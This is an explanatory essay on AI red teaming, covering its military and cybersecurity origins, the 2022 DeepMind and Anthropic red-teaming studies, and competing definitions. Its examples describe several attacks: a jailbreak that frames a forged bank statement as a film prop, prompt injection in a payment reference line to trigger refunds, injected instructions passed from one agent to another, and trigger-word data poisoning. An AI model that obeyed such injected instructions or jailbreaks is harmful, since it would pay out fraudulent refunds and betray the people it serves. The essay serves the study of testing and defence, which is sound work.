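# AI red teaming as an assurance practice: definitions, stages and disputed terms

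## What is red teaming, and where does the term come from?

In AI red teaming, people or programs test an AI system by acting as an adversary. They try to make the system do things its owner never wants it to do, and they report what worked so that the owner can act before a real adversary finds the weakness. The term comes from military exercises in which a red side plays the enemy, and it came to AI through computer security. Companies, governments and researchers now use it for activities with rather different methods and purposes, and they disagree about what it covers.

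### A bank's assistant

An invented example will help explain the terms. A bank puts a customer-service assistant on its website, where logged-in customers can type questions to it. The assistant can look up accounts and issue refunds of up to $100 without asking staff, for instance when a customer has paid a fee by mistake. The bank's payment software rejects any single refund above $100, but a language model alone decides whether a customer should get a refund. The bank bought access to the model from an outside developer, which sells the same model to many other firms.

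The *model* is the trained component, which takes in text and produces text. The *application* is the product the bank has built around the model. It includes the model, the bank's written instructions, its customer data, the tools for lookups and refunds, their permissions, and the people who use the product. In an application without a refund tool, the same model could not pay anyone.

A *safeguard* is a measure meant to prevent harmful behaviour. This assistant has several. The developer trained the model to refuse certain requests, the bank added a filter that checks outgoing replies for other people's account details, and the $100 limit caps the cost of any one mistake.

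A *threat model* describes who might attack or misuse the system, and their aims, access, skill and resources. One threat model for the bank might describe a customer with an ordinary login, no technical training and a grievance about an overdraft fee. Another might describe a fraud ring that controls 2,000 accounts. A $90 refund that the bank does not owe is a nuisance if one customer gets it, but the fraud ring could collect $180,000 by claiming it on every account.

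A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. For example, a model that refuses a plain request for a forged bank statement might comply if a customer says it is a film prop. *Prompt injection* means placing instructions in the model's input, often inside a document it reads, to divert it from its task. A fraudster could write an instruction to approve a refund in the reference line of a payment, which the assistant would read when it looks up the account.

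*Assurance* is justified confidence that a stated claim about a system is true, based on evidence that others can examine. A bank might claim, for example, that no customer can access another customer's balance through its AI assistant. If a tester tries to do so for a week and fails, the bank has some evidence for the claim. The strength of that evidence depends on which attacks the tester tried and how well they carried them out.

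### War games and their umpires

The terms "red team" and "blue team" go back to American defence planning in the early 1960s. Analysts at the RAND Corporation, a think tank that worked for the armed forces, ran simulations in which a red team represented the Soviet Union and a blue team the United States. Robert McNamara, then Secretary of Defense, also set up red and blue teams to explore which company should get a contract for an experimental aircraft, so almost from the start the terms were used for more than simulating an enemy.

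In *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), the Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, called the term, as people then used it, "relatively new" and the activities much older. Its historical cases include German studies of armoured warfare between the world wars and the games of the US Naval War College from 1923 to 1935, which showed that aircraft carriers could act independently of battleships. The Board applied the label to these cases in hindsight and put "red team" in quotation marks in their heading. Its history is more careful than accounts that begin with Sun Tzu, who is traditionally credited with *The Art of War*. Advice to know the enemy is very old, but it doesn't show that a commander appointed a team to attack his own plan.

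Better evidence from the 1960s comes from the Sigma games, a classified series of war games in which Pentagon officials rehearsed the war in Vietnam. The University at Albany's *Glossary of Common Red Teaming Terms* (2019) defines a war game as a simulation without actual forces in which the decisions of players on opposing sides change the course of events. Sigma II-64 ran from 8 to 17 September 1964, weeks after the Gulf of Tonkin incident. The blue team included McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser; General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff; and General Curtis LeMay of the Air Force. The red team included Ray Cline of the Central Intelligence Agency, who pursued China's aims, and Harry Rowen, a Defense Department official who played Ho Chi Minh. A third group, called Control, supervised both teams and decided what each could do.

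Military planners wanted to know, among other things, whether bombing North Vietnam would hinder its support for the insurgency in the South. The game began on an imaginary 12 April 1965. The Blue team sent in divisions and bombed the North, and by the end of the first session its aircraft had destroyed every North Vietnamese target in the game's data. The Red team responded by shelling airfields, undermining the government in Saigon, publicising the horrors of the raids and continuing to send men south. In the last session, Blue was planning landings in North Vietnam and strikes on China. The players concluded that bombing would stiffen the North's will to resist, and that its largely self-sufficient farming economy offered few useful targets. The Johnson administration nevertheless launched Operation Rolling Thunder, a bombing campaign of gradually increasing force, in 1965.

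A game like Sigma II-64 cannot prove that a plan will fail. American officials were guessing at how Hanoi would behave, and Control shaped the outcome by keeping Chinese troops and nuclear weapons out of the first session. But the game did expose the planners' assumption that the enemy would yield to measured pressure, and they had nothing ready if it did not.

The Defense Science Board's account of the Japanese games before the Battle of Midway shows how an organisation can spoil a red team exercise. The Combined Fleet gamed its plan over four days in May 1942, with a red side and umpires. Rear Admiral Ugaki, who presided, set aside the umpires' rulings when they went against the Japanese side, so the plan could not lose. When somebody asked how the carrier force would respond if American carriers appeared on its flank, the answer was vague and nobody followed it up. American carriers did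 appear there in the battle. Several officers thought the plan underestimated the enemy but kept quiet.

### Appointed dissent

An organisation can also test a plan by appointing someone to argue against it without playing an enemy. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021) traces this role, the devil's advocate, to an office that Pope Sixtus V introduced in 1587, whose holder argued against each candidate for sainthood.

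The attack that opened the Yom Kippur War in October 1973 nearly took Israel by surprise despite ample signs that it was coming. The Agranat Commission investigated the failure, and on its recommendation Israeli military intelligence formed a small standing Devil's Advocate Unit. Its analysts examine unlikely scenarios and write the case against the prevailing assessment. The colonel in charge reports to the head of the intelligence directorate rather than to the head of research, whose department's work the unit criticises.

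The unit's record is hard to judge. In 2008 its head conceded that the contrary view had not often turned out to be right. One exception was the withdrawal from Lebanon in 2000. Other analysts foresaw catastrophe in the north, but the unit expected Hezbollah to keep things quiet, and it mostly did until 2006. According to press reports from January 2024, the unit also wrote to senior military and political decision-makers on 21 and 26 September 2023 to warn of a possible Hamas attack, which came on 7 October.

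People whose duty is to disagree will often be wrong, so counting their correct forecasts is a poor way to measure their worth. Their frequent errors also give busy readers a reason to discount them. In Washington in 1964 and in Israel in 2023, warnings reached senior officials but did not change their actions enough.

### What the defence texts include

The Defense Science Board used the term broadly, for teams that an enterprise sets up to challenge its own plans, programmes and assumptions. Some act as surrogate adversaries, such as the opposing forces at Army training centres, engineers who invent counters to American weapons, and teams that try to break into computer systems. Others serve as devil's advocates. The Board's example was the commission on ballistic missile threats that Donald Rumsfeld chaired in 1998, which examined the same data as the intelligence agencies and reached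 different conclusions. (Rumsfeld was Secretary of Defense by the time the Board reported.) The Board also counted advisory boards of experienced outsiders when they give a leader judgement from beyond the usual channels.

The British ministry defines red teaming differently, as the independent use of structured, creative and critical thinking techniques to help someone make a better-informed decision or produce a more robust product. Under this definition, a red team rigorously analyses and challenges an organisation's plans, programmes, ideas and assumptions. The ministry complains that people often confuse red teams with *red cells*, which are groups that adopt the viewpoint of an adversary. Playing the attacker, the military activity closest to what hackers and AI testers now do, is therefore central to the American account of red teaming but somewhat peripheral to the British one.

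The ministry emphasises errors of judgement. Its 2021 edition moves away from formal teams and towards a "red team mindset", a set of quick habits for catching one's own biases. Kardos and Dexter's *A Simple Handbook for Non-Traditional Red Teaming*, a guide from Australia's defence research organisation, also starts from bias and mental short cuts. This usage was still current in April 2026, when WiredGov (2026) circulated the British definition in a notice headed *Red Teaming Handbook*. Defining red teaming only as simulated attack leaves out a good part of the official literature.

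Both bodies care a great deal about how a red team relates to the people it challenges. The ministry prefers outsiders with no stake in the plan, and suggests a team of four to eight, ideally six. It acknowledges drawbacks: the planners may resent the team, the work takes time, and an unscrupulous boss can use a red team to make an unfair attack. The Board lists other ways a team can fail. It may tell its sponsor what the sponsor wants to hear, be so removed from the decision that nobody listens, or leak its findings and lose the trust of the people it was meant to help.

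How much a team should know about its target is a separate choice, and the US missile defence programme made it differently for different teams. One long-running project took about half a dozen young officers and civilians at a time, most of them recent engineering graduates, and gave them no classified information about the American system. They designed countermeasures with commercial software and standard machine tools, and often built them. Several flew in tests, but the Board was unsure that the project had had much effect on missile defence. Other teams looked for inherent weaknesses in the defence system itself, which required a continuous and detailed exchange with its designers. The Board thought that the programme had struggled to keep that up. From the young engineers' successes, the programme could learn roughly what a poorly informed adversary with modest means could do, but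 their failures would reveal little about an adversary with a spy inside the programme.

A bad red team can also do harm. If people only go through the motions of devil's advocacy, the ministry warns, confidence in the plan may rise "because it has apparently been tested, when in reality it has not". The Board had a recent example in Millennium Challenge 2002, a large exercise that its organisers had described as an experiment with some free play for the opposing force. After hearing about the concerns of that force's commander, the Board judged the exercise more a demonstration than an experiment, with events orchestrated in advance.

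### Eligible Receiver 97

Red-team attacks on computers came as a shock to the Pentagon in 1997, during an exercise called Eligible Receiver 97 that ran from 9 to 13 June. *Exercise ELIGIBLE RECEIVER 97*, a set of briefing slides from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, describes it as the first large-scale exercise to test the American response to an attack on information infrastructure. The slides do not establish that it was the first time anyone had red-teamed a computer. By 2003, the Defense Science Board listed attacks on computers among the ordinary jobs of a red team.

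The attackers came from the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service. They played hostile forces from North Korea, Iran and Cuba that wanted to force a change in American policy, according to *Eligible Receiver 97* (Martelle, 2018), an essay that accompanied newly declassified documents. Staff from several agencies made up the blue team. Senior officials had authorised the operation, but much of the Defense Department did not know about it while the NSA team carried out its reconnaissance that spring, according to Hackcurio's *They now know that the horse is out of the barn*.

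The first phase was a paper exercise in which the red team attacked power systems and emergency telephone lines in several American cities, using weaknesses that assessors had judged to be real. In the second phase, the team actually broke into many defence computer systems, where it denied service, changed and removed data, and interrupted e-mail, using only hacking tools that anyone could obtain. A third phase, which became public only with the documents that Martelle describes, combined the computer attacks with physical ones. Role-players hijacked a ship at sea, and the scenario included hostages at satellite tracking sites in Guam and Hawaii.

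The intrusions are stronger evidence than the blackouts because they show what this attacker did, rather than what the assessors believed an attacker could do. Later accounts tend to exaggerate the intrusions. SC Media's *Book 'Dark Territory' chronicles how NSA hacked DoD command-control systems*, an article about Fred Kaplan's history of cyber war, says the NSA broke into the department's entire network in four days, but the Joint Chiefs claimed only "many" systems.

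The defenders' failures were more telling than the break-ins. The Joint Chiefs found little ability to detect or assess an attack, no structure for coordinating the department's defence, decision-making too slow for the pace of events, and great difficulty in establishing who was responsible. Observers also noted uncertainty over whether an intrusion was a matter for the military or the police. An inventory of software flaws would not have revealed these problems, because they lay in how people and offices worked together. Keith Abernethy, who chose the red team's targets, said afterwards that it had the blue team on the run by the third day and had used only about 30 per cent of what it could have. The 30 per cent figure is his own untested estimate.

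Most red-team findings are never independently checked, but a real incident tested the findings of this exercise. In February 1998, intruders used a well-known flaw in the Solaris operating system to move through Defense Department networks, in an incident code-named Solar Sunrise. The worst case officials considered was a coordinated strategic attack, perhaps linked to operations in the Gulf. The FBI traced the intrusions to two sixteen-year-olds in California. The Joint Chiefs concluded that the incident confirmed the exercise's findings: warning was still ineffective, intrusion detection was still insufficient, and attackers were still hard to identify.

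In December 1998 the US Department of Defense set up a joint task force for computer network defence, a forerunner of today's US Cyber Command. The meaning of "red team" was still unsettled. The Joint Chiefs' list of measures taken against Solar Sunrise included forming a "Red Team" to reverse-engineer the attacks, which is analysis after the event and has little to do with playing an enemy.

### Red team or penetration test?

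As more organisations paid people to break into their computers, they needed to tell the services apart. In an early attempt, the Defense Science Board's *The Cyber Operations Readiness Triad (CORT)* (2001) names vulnerability assessments, vulnerability evaluations and red teaming as three activities. The Cyber Scheme, which examines and certifies security testers, gives a current British set of definitions in *Red Team Definition*. Under these definitions, testers doing a vulnerability assessment run automated scanners and report the weaknesses they find, without exploiting any. In a penetration test, they also exploit weaknesses, or show that they could, within a scope that the client sets. In a red team exercise, they imitate a likely attacker, try to evade detection, and test the organisation's defences as a whole.

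Suppose the bank with the refund assistant orders a penetration test. It gives the testers a list of targets, such as its website and the interface through which the assistant issues refunds. The testers search those targets for exploitable weaknesses, rule out false alarms and recommend repairs. Their aim is a thorough list of weaknesses. A red team starts with something an attacker would want, such as money from customers' accounts, and looks for a way to get it. The team might go through the assistant, a call-centre worker who opens the wrong attachment, or an unlocked door. It succeeds if it reaches its goal, and it may pass dozens of weaknesses on the way without recording them.

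The bank's security staff can know all about a penetration test, since a flaw in the website is there whether or not they are watching. A red team exercise also tests their ordinary alertness, so warning them would invalidate the result, and usually only a few people are told. How stealthy the attackers are varies more than the definitions suggest. QinetiQ (2024), a British defence and security firm, sells an exercise in which its team imitates an adversary who cares less about staying hidden than about finishing the job and withdrawing before the defenders can respond. Even that exercise tests whether alerts are accurate and whether the client's plans for handling an incident work, which a penetration test need not do.

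A red team is not always a better choice than a penetration test. The Cyber Scheme's *Red Team Manager Assessment* (2026), a brochure advertising a qualification for red team managers, argues that a test with a fixed scope and budget is unlikely to give a true view of an organisation's security, because organised criminals accept no limits of scope, budget or time. The argument has some merit, but a hired red team also has a budget, an end date and laws to obey. It may also reach the money by the first route it tries and leave the others unexamined. The Cyber Scheme itself notes that clients' belief in red teaming as the superior service is not necessarily accurate. A bank that has never had anyone check its new website should probably start with a penetration test and keep the red team for when it thinks its defenders are ready.

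Clients cannot rely on the label alone. The Cyber Scheme complains of "wildly differing contracts" for the same scope, and of buyers who choose on price because they do not understand what they are buying. Financial regulators have dealt with this by prescribing how such tests on banks should be run.

### How an engagement runs

A cyber red team engagement begins with a small group inside the client, called the control group or white team. At the bank, it might consist of the chief risk officer and two colleagues. They agree with the red team's manager on what they want to learn from the exercise, which risks the bank will tolerate and how much it will spend. They also agree on the *rules of engagement*, which set out what the team may attack, by what means, and when it must stop. The bank would surely forbid anything that could halt its live payments system. Testers who will enter buildings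 carry a letter of authorisation naming people who can vouch for them at night.

The bank next chooses which kind of attacker the red team will imitate. The options range from amateurs with downloaded tools to the intelligence services of a hostile state, and they differ in skill, patience and money. The red team builds a scenario from what investigators know about the methods of the likeliest groups. If the bank picks the wrong attacker, even a flawless exercise will test it against a threat it is unlikely to face.

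The team then gathers information, at first without touching the bank's systems. It can learn which software the bank uses from job advertisements, and whom to impersonate from staff profiles. The team uses this information to try to get in. Its first foothold, called the *beachhead*, may be only one employee's laptop. If the team fails to get in and time is running short, the control group may offer what testers call a leg-up, such as a working account inside the network. This lets the exercise continue, but the bank can no longer conclude that an outsider would have got in, or that its staff would have missed the entry. The Cyber Scheme expects a competent manager to explain how each kind of leg-up affects the evidence on detection and response.

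From their initial foothold, the attackers search for passwords and other credentials that give access to more machines, and move from one to the next towards the scenario's target. Security testers call this lateral movement. The team keeps evidence of its actions because the bank will later want to match them against its own alarms. The control group follows events and may have to step in if the defenders, who believe they face criminals, are about to shut down something important, or if an employee is reacting badly. The Cyber Scheme lists staff welfare, and even the likelihood of physical attack, among the things a manager must consider. At the end, the team may take a harmless sample of data to prove that it could have taken the rest, or just explain what damage an adversary could have done from the point it reached.

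The defenders learn the full details only at this point, when the red and blue teams review the exercise together and compare what the attackers did with what the defenders saw. Sometimes they continue as a *purple team*, in which the attackers repeat a technique until the defenders have adjusted their software to catch it. The client also receives a written report. The Cyber Scheme asks for a summary of the commercial implications of critical findings, a technical account of the methods and successful attack routes, and recommendations that the client can act on.

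The last stage is repair, followed by another test to see whether the repairs hold. Eligible Receiver set a pattern here too. *Eligible Receiver 97-1*, a partly declassified Department of Defense briefing on what should come next, proposes that later exercises include red teams for computer network attack and validate the solutions to the lessons learned.

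## What changed when the term moved from cybersecurity to AI?

In February 2017, researchers from universities, technology companies and policy institutes met in Oxford to discuss how criminals and governments might misuse AI. A year later, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) advised the field to borrow good practice from disciplines with more experience of misuse, such as computer security. Its example was red teaming, which workshop participants had thought clearly worth adopting.

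They thought the security testers' practice would suit two areas particularly well. One was AI-assisted hacking and defence against it. The other was adversarial machine learning, which studies inputs that make a trained model fail, such as a slightly altered photograph that an image classifier mislabels. But they wanted AI developers to look for "safety issues" as well as security weaknesses, which gave red teams a wider job than they usually had in computer security. They left open whether a red team could find most of an AI system's serious weaknesses, or whether there were too many places to attack.

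*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) urged organisations that develop AI to run red team exercises and share their methods, but warned that existing methods were insufficient for AI. According to *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (2021), most AI red teams worked inside large companies and government laboratories. The paper also said that AI red teaming could become a natural extension of the security community if it acquired new expertise.

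### Two experiments in 2022

The studies that shaped the current use of the term were about chatbots. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, used one language model to test another. They tested a chatbot built on Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model. Gopher also generated the test questions, by continuing a list that the researchers had started. The chatbot answered each question, and a smaller model trained to recognise offensive text scored the answers. It classified 18,444 of the half a million replies as offensive, or 3.7 per cent.

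The researchers then trained the attacking model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for questions that drew offensive replies. In the most aggressive version, over 40 per cent of its questions succeeded. But 78 per cent of its questions contained the word "invisible", because training had favoured asking the chatbot what it would do if nobody could see it, which it answered badly. The higher success rate came largely from repeatedly exploiting this one weakness. Perez and colleagues also warn that a flawed scorer can miss whole kinds of failure.

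For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic, another AI company, used people as attackers. They recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States, mostly through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and asked them to get an AI assistant to say obnoxious, offensive or harmful things. The workers made 38,961 attempts. At each turn, a worker saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one, then rated the attack from 0 to 4 at the end of the conversation. The researchers trained a scoring model on the workers' choices between replies and used it to make the assistant safer.

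The researchers compared models of three sizes and four types. The first type was a plain language model, and the second was given examples of good behaviour to follow. The third produced sixteen replies and showed the worker only the two that a scoring model judged least harmful. The fourth was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewarded replies that got high marks from the scoring model. Judged by those marks, larger models of the fourth type were harder to attack, while the other types showed no such trend. But the fourth type had been trained to raise those marks, and the workers' own ratings showed no clear trend with size. The third type was the hardest to attack, though often because it gave evasive answers.

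The attacks were less varied than their number suggests. About 50 workers made roughly 80 per cent of them. Some workers reused a template, asking for an insulting term for one group after another, because they earned more by finishing tasks quickly. Nobody tried to get the models to write harmful computer code. The dataset also had no attacks that asked a model to play a malevolent character, though this worked well when the researchers informally attacked their own models.

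### A different target and a different kind of failure

Both teams tested a model through its text inputs and outputs, whereas a cyber red team attacks an organisation through its machines, staff and procedures. Suppose the developer that sold the model to the bank with the refund assistant had run an experiment like Anthropic's before the sale. The developer might have learned that customers could provoke the model into insulting them, but it would have learned nothing about refunds, because the model had no refund tool yet. Nor would it have learned whether a fraud ring could collect on 2,000 accounts, which depends partly on the bank's payment software.

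The meaning of failure changed too. A computer network's defences fail when an intruder gets in without permission, and the network's owner can usually establish whether that happened. A chatbot's user is allowed to type, so the failure is in the reply, which somebody has to judge. Ganguli and colleagues left "harmful" undefined and relied on their workers' judgement. They later had three reviewers rate each of 1,000 conversations and compared these ratings with the attackers' own. Agreement was 0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure, and to 0.55 when they also left out the attackers' ratings. Judging some replies required expertise that the workers may not have had, such as the chemistry needed to tell whether a recipe for methamphetamine would work.

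A system can also fail in this way without an adversary. Only 2.3 per cent of the questions in DeepMind's first batch were offensive. The chatbot sometimes gave offensive replies to innocent questions, so an ordinary customer making small talk could have received one. A security tester would probably call such a reply a defect rather than a successful attack.

Some AI failures are a matter of degree. Harguess and Ward (2025), in *Offensive Security for AI Systems*, point out that an attacker may only lower a model's accuracy, say by 10 per cent, and the tester must decide whether the drop matters where the system is used. A drop that is tolerable in software for sorting holiday photographs might be dangerous in a pedestrian detector.

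### Variable behaviour and incomplete repairs

A flaw in a bank's login page normally works the same way each time a tester exploits it, but a language model can answer the same message differently because it usually generates its words partly at random. Suppose a message has a one in a hundred chance of getting the bank's AI assistant to issue a refund, and each attempt is independent. A tester who tries it ten times has about a 90 per cent chance of seeing ten refusals. A fraud ring that sends it once from each of 2,000 accounts can expect about twenty refunds. Harguess and Ward describe the failures of traditional systems as deterministic and those of AI systems as non-deterministic. This distinction is slightly too sharp, because ordinary software also has faults that appear only under heavy load or when two events happen in a particular order, but testers of language models have to expect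 variation in nearly every result.

Repairs differ for a related reason. A programmer who forgot to check what users type into a form can add the check, often with a small change to the code. No single line of code makes a model comply when a user flatters it. The developer can train the model on examples of the attack, but a rephrased version may still work. Even Anthropic's safest models in the 2022 study still produced some harmful replies. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) note in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that researchers have made little progress against adversarial examples for image classifiers in over a decade of study. A tester can check that an ordinary software repair has closed the hole, but after a model has had more training, the tester can often establish only that the attack works less frequently.

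But computer security has persistent weaknesses too. Sinha and colleagues give the examples of Spectre, a class of flaws in the design of modern processors, and the Border Gateway Protocol, an insecure system for routing internet traffic that is too entrenched to replace. Engineers live with both by blocking particular attacks where they can, making others harder to carry out, and adding layers of defence. Sinha and colleagues recommend the same approach for AI, with designs that remain safe when the model fails. The bank's $100 limit is one such defence, because it holds however persuasive the customer is. The bank has no equally firm limit to stop a reply that encourages a desperate customer to harm himself.

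### Who knows about the test

A cyber red team hides from the defenders to test them. The Anthropic study had no such defenders. The researchers built the interface, warned the workers about upsetting material, asked how they felt about the work, and used their attacks to improve the models. They did hide which model each worker was talking to, but this helped them compare the models fairly.

Open testing lets developers give testers better access and act on the findings at once. But it cannot show whether anyone at the bank would notice if 2,000 customers sent the assistant the same odd message in one afternoon.

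Red teams can also test AI systems covertly, and Harguess and Ward describe how such a test might run. The team chooses an objective and studies the target, then gains access to the model or trains a substitute to practise on without alerting the defenders. It then develops and launches the attack, and records the damage and the warning signs that the defenders missed.

### Agents bring the practices closer

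AI red teaming differs most from cyber red teaming when the system is a chatbot that only produces text. The difference is smaller for *agents*, which are AI systems that can take a series of actions using tools, such as the bank's assistant. If a prompt injection gets the assistant to issue a refund, the failure is an unauthorised transaction, which a security tester would recognise. The bank can count the money and search its logs. It can also fix part of the problem in the usual way, by reducing the assistant's permissions.

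An agent also gives an attacker more ways in, since it may read e-mails, web pages and files written by strangers. Sinha and colleagues expect weaknesses in complex AI systems to come less from the model alone than from its dependence on other software, and they warn that components that are safe individually can be unsafe together. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, extend this concern to systems in which several agents work with each other and with people. Suppose the bank adds a second agent that summarises complaints for the first. Testers who examine each agent alone could miss that the second copies a fraudster's instructions into its summaries and the first obeys them.

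AI agents don't always behave the same way, so a security team that tests one as it would test a login page could miss an attack that works one time in a hundred. The team needs practices from both cybersecurity and AI testing.

### Is prompting enough?

In 2023, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, argued that people were using the term "AI red teaming" too narrowly. Thousands of people had just signed up to coax language models into misbehaving at DEF CON, a hacker conference, which gave the impression that AI red teaming mainly meant typing prompts. CSET thought this was closer to stress testing, in which testers push software to its limits, than to traditional cyber red teaming. The narrow use of the term also left out AI systems that take no written instructions, such as those that analyse images.

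CSET also objected that prompting tends to address safety (harm from misuse or malfunction) at the expense of security (defence against malicious actors). An attacker may steal the model, or tamper with its training data so that a particular word triggers bad behaviour. Google and Nvidia had already published accounts of red teaming that went beyond prompts, so CSET was criticising a popular use of the term more than every company's practice. It wanted a shared definition that covered safety and security, and it regarded red teaming as one phase of a larger testing programme.

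Agents have since weakened part of this argument, because a prompt can now lead to a theft. CSET itself mentioned the danger of attackers taking data through tools connected to a chatbot. But prompting still can't show the bank's supplier whether an employee could steal a copy of the model. In another article, on threat models and tools, CSET describes a red team hired to test a bank's physical security. Lockpicks help the team test the doors, but they look suspicious if its members are trying to talk their way past the staff. A text box is likewise suited to only some of the tests a team might need to run.

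Sinha and colleagues offer some evidence that AI researchers concentrate on the model. They draw on an earlier review in which several of them examined 99 papers on AI red teaming and 69 on cyber red teaming. The comparison records which stages of an engagement each paper mentions. All 99 AI papers described exploiting an AI component, and none of the cyber papers did. None of the AI papers reported pre-engagement work, in which the team and its client agree on scope and rules. Nor did any report scanning a system for ways in, analysing its vulnerabilities, or exploiting a flaw in ordinary software.

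This is good evidence that the two literatures barely overlap, but weaker evidence about what red teams do. A researcher who publishes a new jailbreak may have no client, and so no scope to negotiate. A company that conducts a full engagement may never publish it, because most organisations have strong reasons to keep their findings private, as Ganguli and colleagues observe. The result also depends on how the reviewers chose the papers, which Sinha and colleagues do not explain in the later paper. If they searched for attacks on models, every paper they found would contain one.

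The count of papers also depends on how their activities are labelled. Before their experiment, Ganguli and colleagues interviewed specialists in online safety, wrote warnings for the workers and obtained the workers' agreement to the terms of the task. A generous reader might count this as pre-engagement work, but a security tester looking for an agreed threat model and rules of engagement would not. The count also does not measure how well anyone carried out a stage, and it gives a study with 38,961 attacks the same weight as one with a dozen.

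### Should AI red teams join the cyber red teams?

Sinha and colleagues call AI red teaming a "domain-specific evolution" of cyber red teaming, meaning that it should keep the older discipline's structure and add the knowledge that AI requires. An attacker does not care whether a weakness is in the model or in the software around it, so a team that tests only one of them imitates an attacker poorly. Security testers also have decades of experience with rules of engagement, threat models and shared tools. They have already adapted to the internet, cloud computing and network-connected household devices, and Sinha and colleagues expect them to adapt to AI.

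At the bank, this would mean a joint team of security testers and people who understand language models. They would agree on the rules, choose an attacker to imitate, such as the fraud ring, and look for the easiest route to the money. If getting a password from a call-centre worker is easier than getting refunds from the assistant, the team would use the password. Sinha and colleagues report complaints that jailbreak researchers neglect to compare routes in this way and work to extract information that anybody could find with a web search.

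The bank would also have a procedure for reporting what it found to others. In *coordinated vulnerability disclosure*, the finder reports a flaw to the affected suppliers and gives them time to fix it before making it public. This matters when many firms use the same or similar models. Sinha and colleagues cite a method for extracting training data that researchers disclosed to OpenAI. OpenAI patched the weakness, but Google later released models that had it too.

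Sinha and colleagues also present the opposing view, that AI and conventional software differ in kind. Its supporters want separate disclosure centres and separate reward schemes for people who report AI flaws, and they fear that applying the habits of computer security will impose the wrong structure on a fast-changing field. Sinha and colleagues reply that even if the systems differ in kind, their vulnerabilities do not, because attackers take the easiest route through both.

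The reply is convincing for the fraud ring but less so when there is no attacker, as when a chatbot insults a polite customer or gives dangerous advice to someone who is unwell. Cloud computing gave attackers new targets, but the main concern was still unauthorised access, whereas AI has brought different kinds of harm. Sinha and colleagues recognise this when they tell cyber red teams to consult psychologists about mental harm and virologists about weapons. A team that follows this advice will need members and standards of success from outside computer security. The case for joint teams is therefore strongest for agents and other products with access to money, data or machinery, and weakest for judging what a model should say.

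### The older habit of questioning plans

Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta make a different criticism, that AI companies have reduced red teaming to a search for flaws in finished models. They regard it as an exercise in critical thinking, in which people from several disciplines ask what an organisation has done, or failed to do, that could make its plan go wrong. They argue that when testing starts only after the model is finished, nobody is asking whether the company should have built the product.

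They propose restoring the wider purpose of red teaming at three levels. *Micro-level* red teaming examines the model, and includes the attacks that most people now associate with the term. *Macro-level* red teaming covers the whole system through seven stages: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. *Meta-level* red teaming examines risks that arise when models, users, organisations and their surroundings interact. Findings should pass between the levels, so that testers re-examine the system when they find a flaw in the model, and use what they learn about how people use the system to guide tests of the model.

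At inception, the bank's red team would ask why a language model should decide on refunds at all. If most requests concern duplicate fees, a simple rule could detect and repay them, and customers could not change its decision by arguing. At the design stage, the team might ask how staff would stop a run of bad payments. After launch, it would watch for changes in how the assistant and its users behave. When the bank retired the assistant, the team would ask what had happened to the stored conversations, which contain account details. Lawyers and call-centre staff could contribute to most of this work without writing adversarial prompts.

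The history behind the proposal is only partly right. Majumdar and colleagues trace red teaming to a war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which red pieces represented the enemy. By their own account, then, playing the adversary was part of the practice from the start. Critical thinking was also part of it, as shown by the devil's advocates in military intelligence and the definition the British defence ministry still uses. The Sigma games combined the two, as officials playing Hanoi exposed a bad assumption by acting as an enemy. AI developers have neglected the critical-thinking branch of the tradition, and they inherited much of that neglect from computer security, which Majumdar and colleagues also accuse of treating red teaming as purely adversarial.

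Sinha and colleagues and Majumdar and colleagues both want AI teams to learn from cybersecurity. Majumdar and colleagues recommend threat models and coordinated disclosure, but caution that security practice may not transfer well to systems that behave probabilistically. The two groups disagree over whether a red team needs something to attack. Sinha and colleagues would send the team against the bank's working system, where it could prove that the fraud ring can get its $180,000. Majumdar and colleagues would put people in the meeting where the bank first discussed the assistant, when the plan would be easy to change but the danger could not yet be proved.

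Their framework remains a proposal, and they report no trial of it. It is also so broad that it includes work data protection officers, lawyers and quality engineers already do under other names. If the bank called all of this work red teaming, it would have to explain each time what the team had done, because a review of how long it keeps old conversations provides very different evidence from an attempt to rob the bank.

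## How do the definitions of AI red teaming differ?

The best-known official definition of AI red teaming comes from *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023 and which was in force for less than fifteen months. The order defined AI red teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system", and added that testers often work alongside the system's developers and under controlled conditions. It also stated that dedicated red teams using adversarial methods do most of this testing, and that the flaws could include harmful or discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behaviour and risks from misuse.

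President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 (White House, *House Document 119-28*, 2025). Its definition still matters because later texts reuse phrases from it, and because the order shows how easily the term shifts in meaning.

The definition concerned AI *systems*, a term the order defined broadly enough to include any software that works partly by AI, such as the bank's refund assistant. But the order mainly used "red teaming" in a reporting rule for very powerful *models*, under which the companies developing them had to send the government their red-team results. Until official guidance on such tests existed, those results had to include any findings on whether a model made biological weapons easier to obtain, found and exploited software flaws, or could copy itself. These findings are largely about what a model can do for a user who wants its help. A tester can often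 produce them without attacking anything, by asking the model for help and judging the quality of its answers.

### Does there have to be an adversary?

*AI hacking in the White House's executive order*, from the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, contrasted the order's definition of AI red teaming with the one that security specialists were used to, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for technical standards. NIST's security glossary defines a red team as a group authorised and organised to imitate an adversary's attacks on an enterprise's security. The Center pointed out that the order's definition was not limited to security, and that testing could satisfy it without any adversarial attack. The order said only that red teaming was "most often" done with adversarial methods, which left room for other methods.

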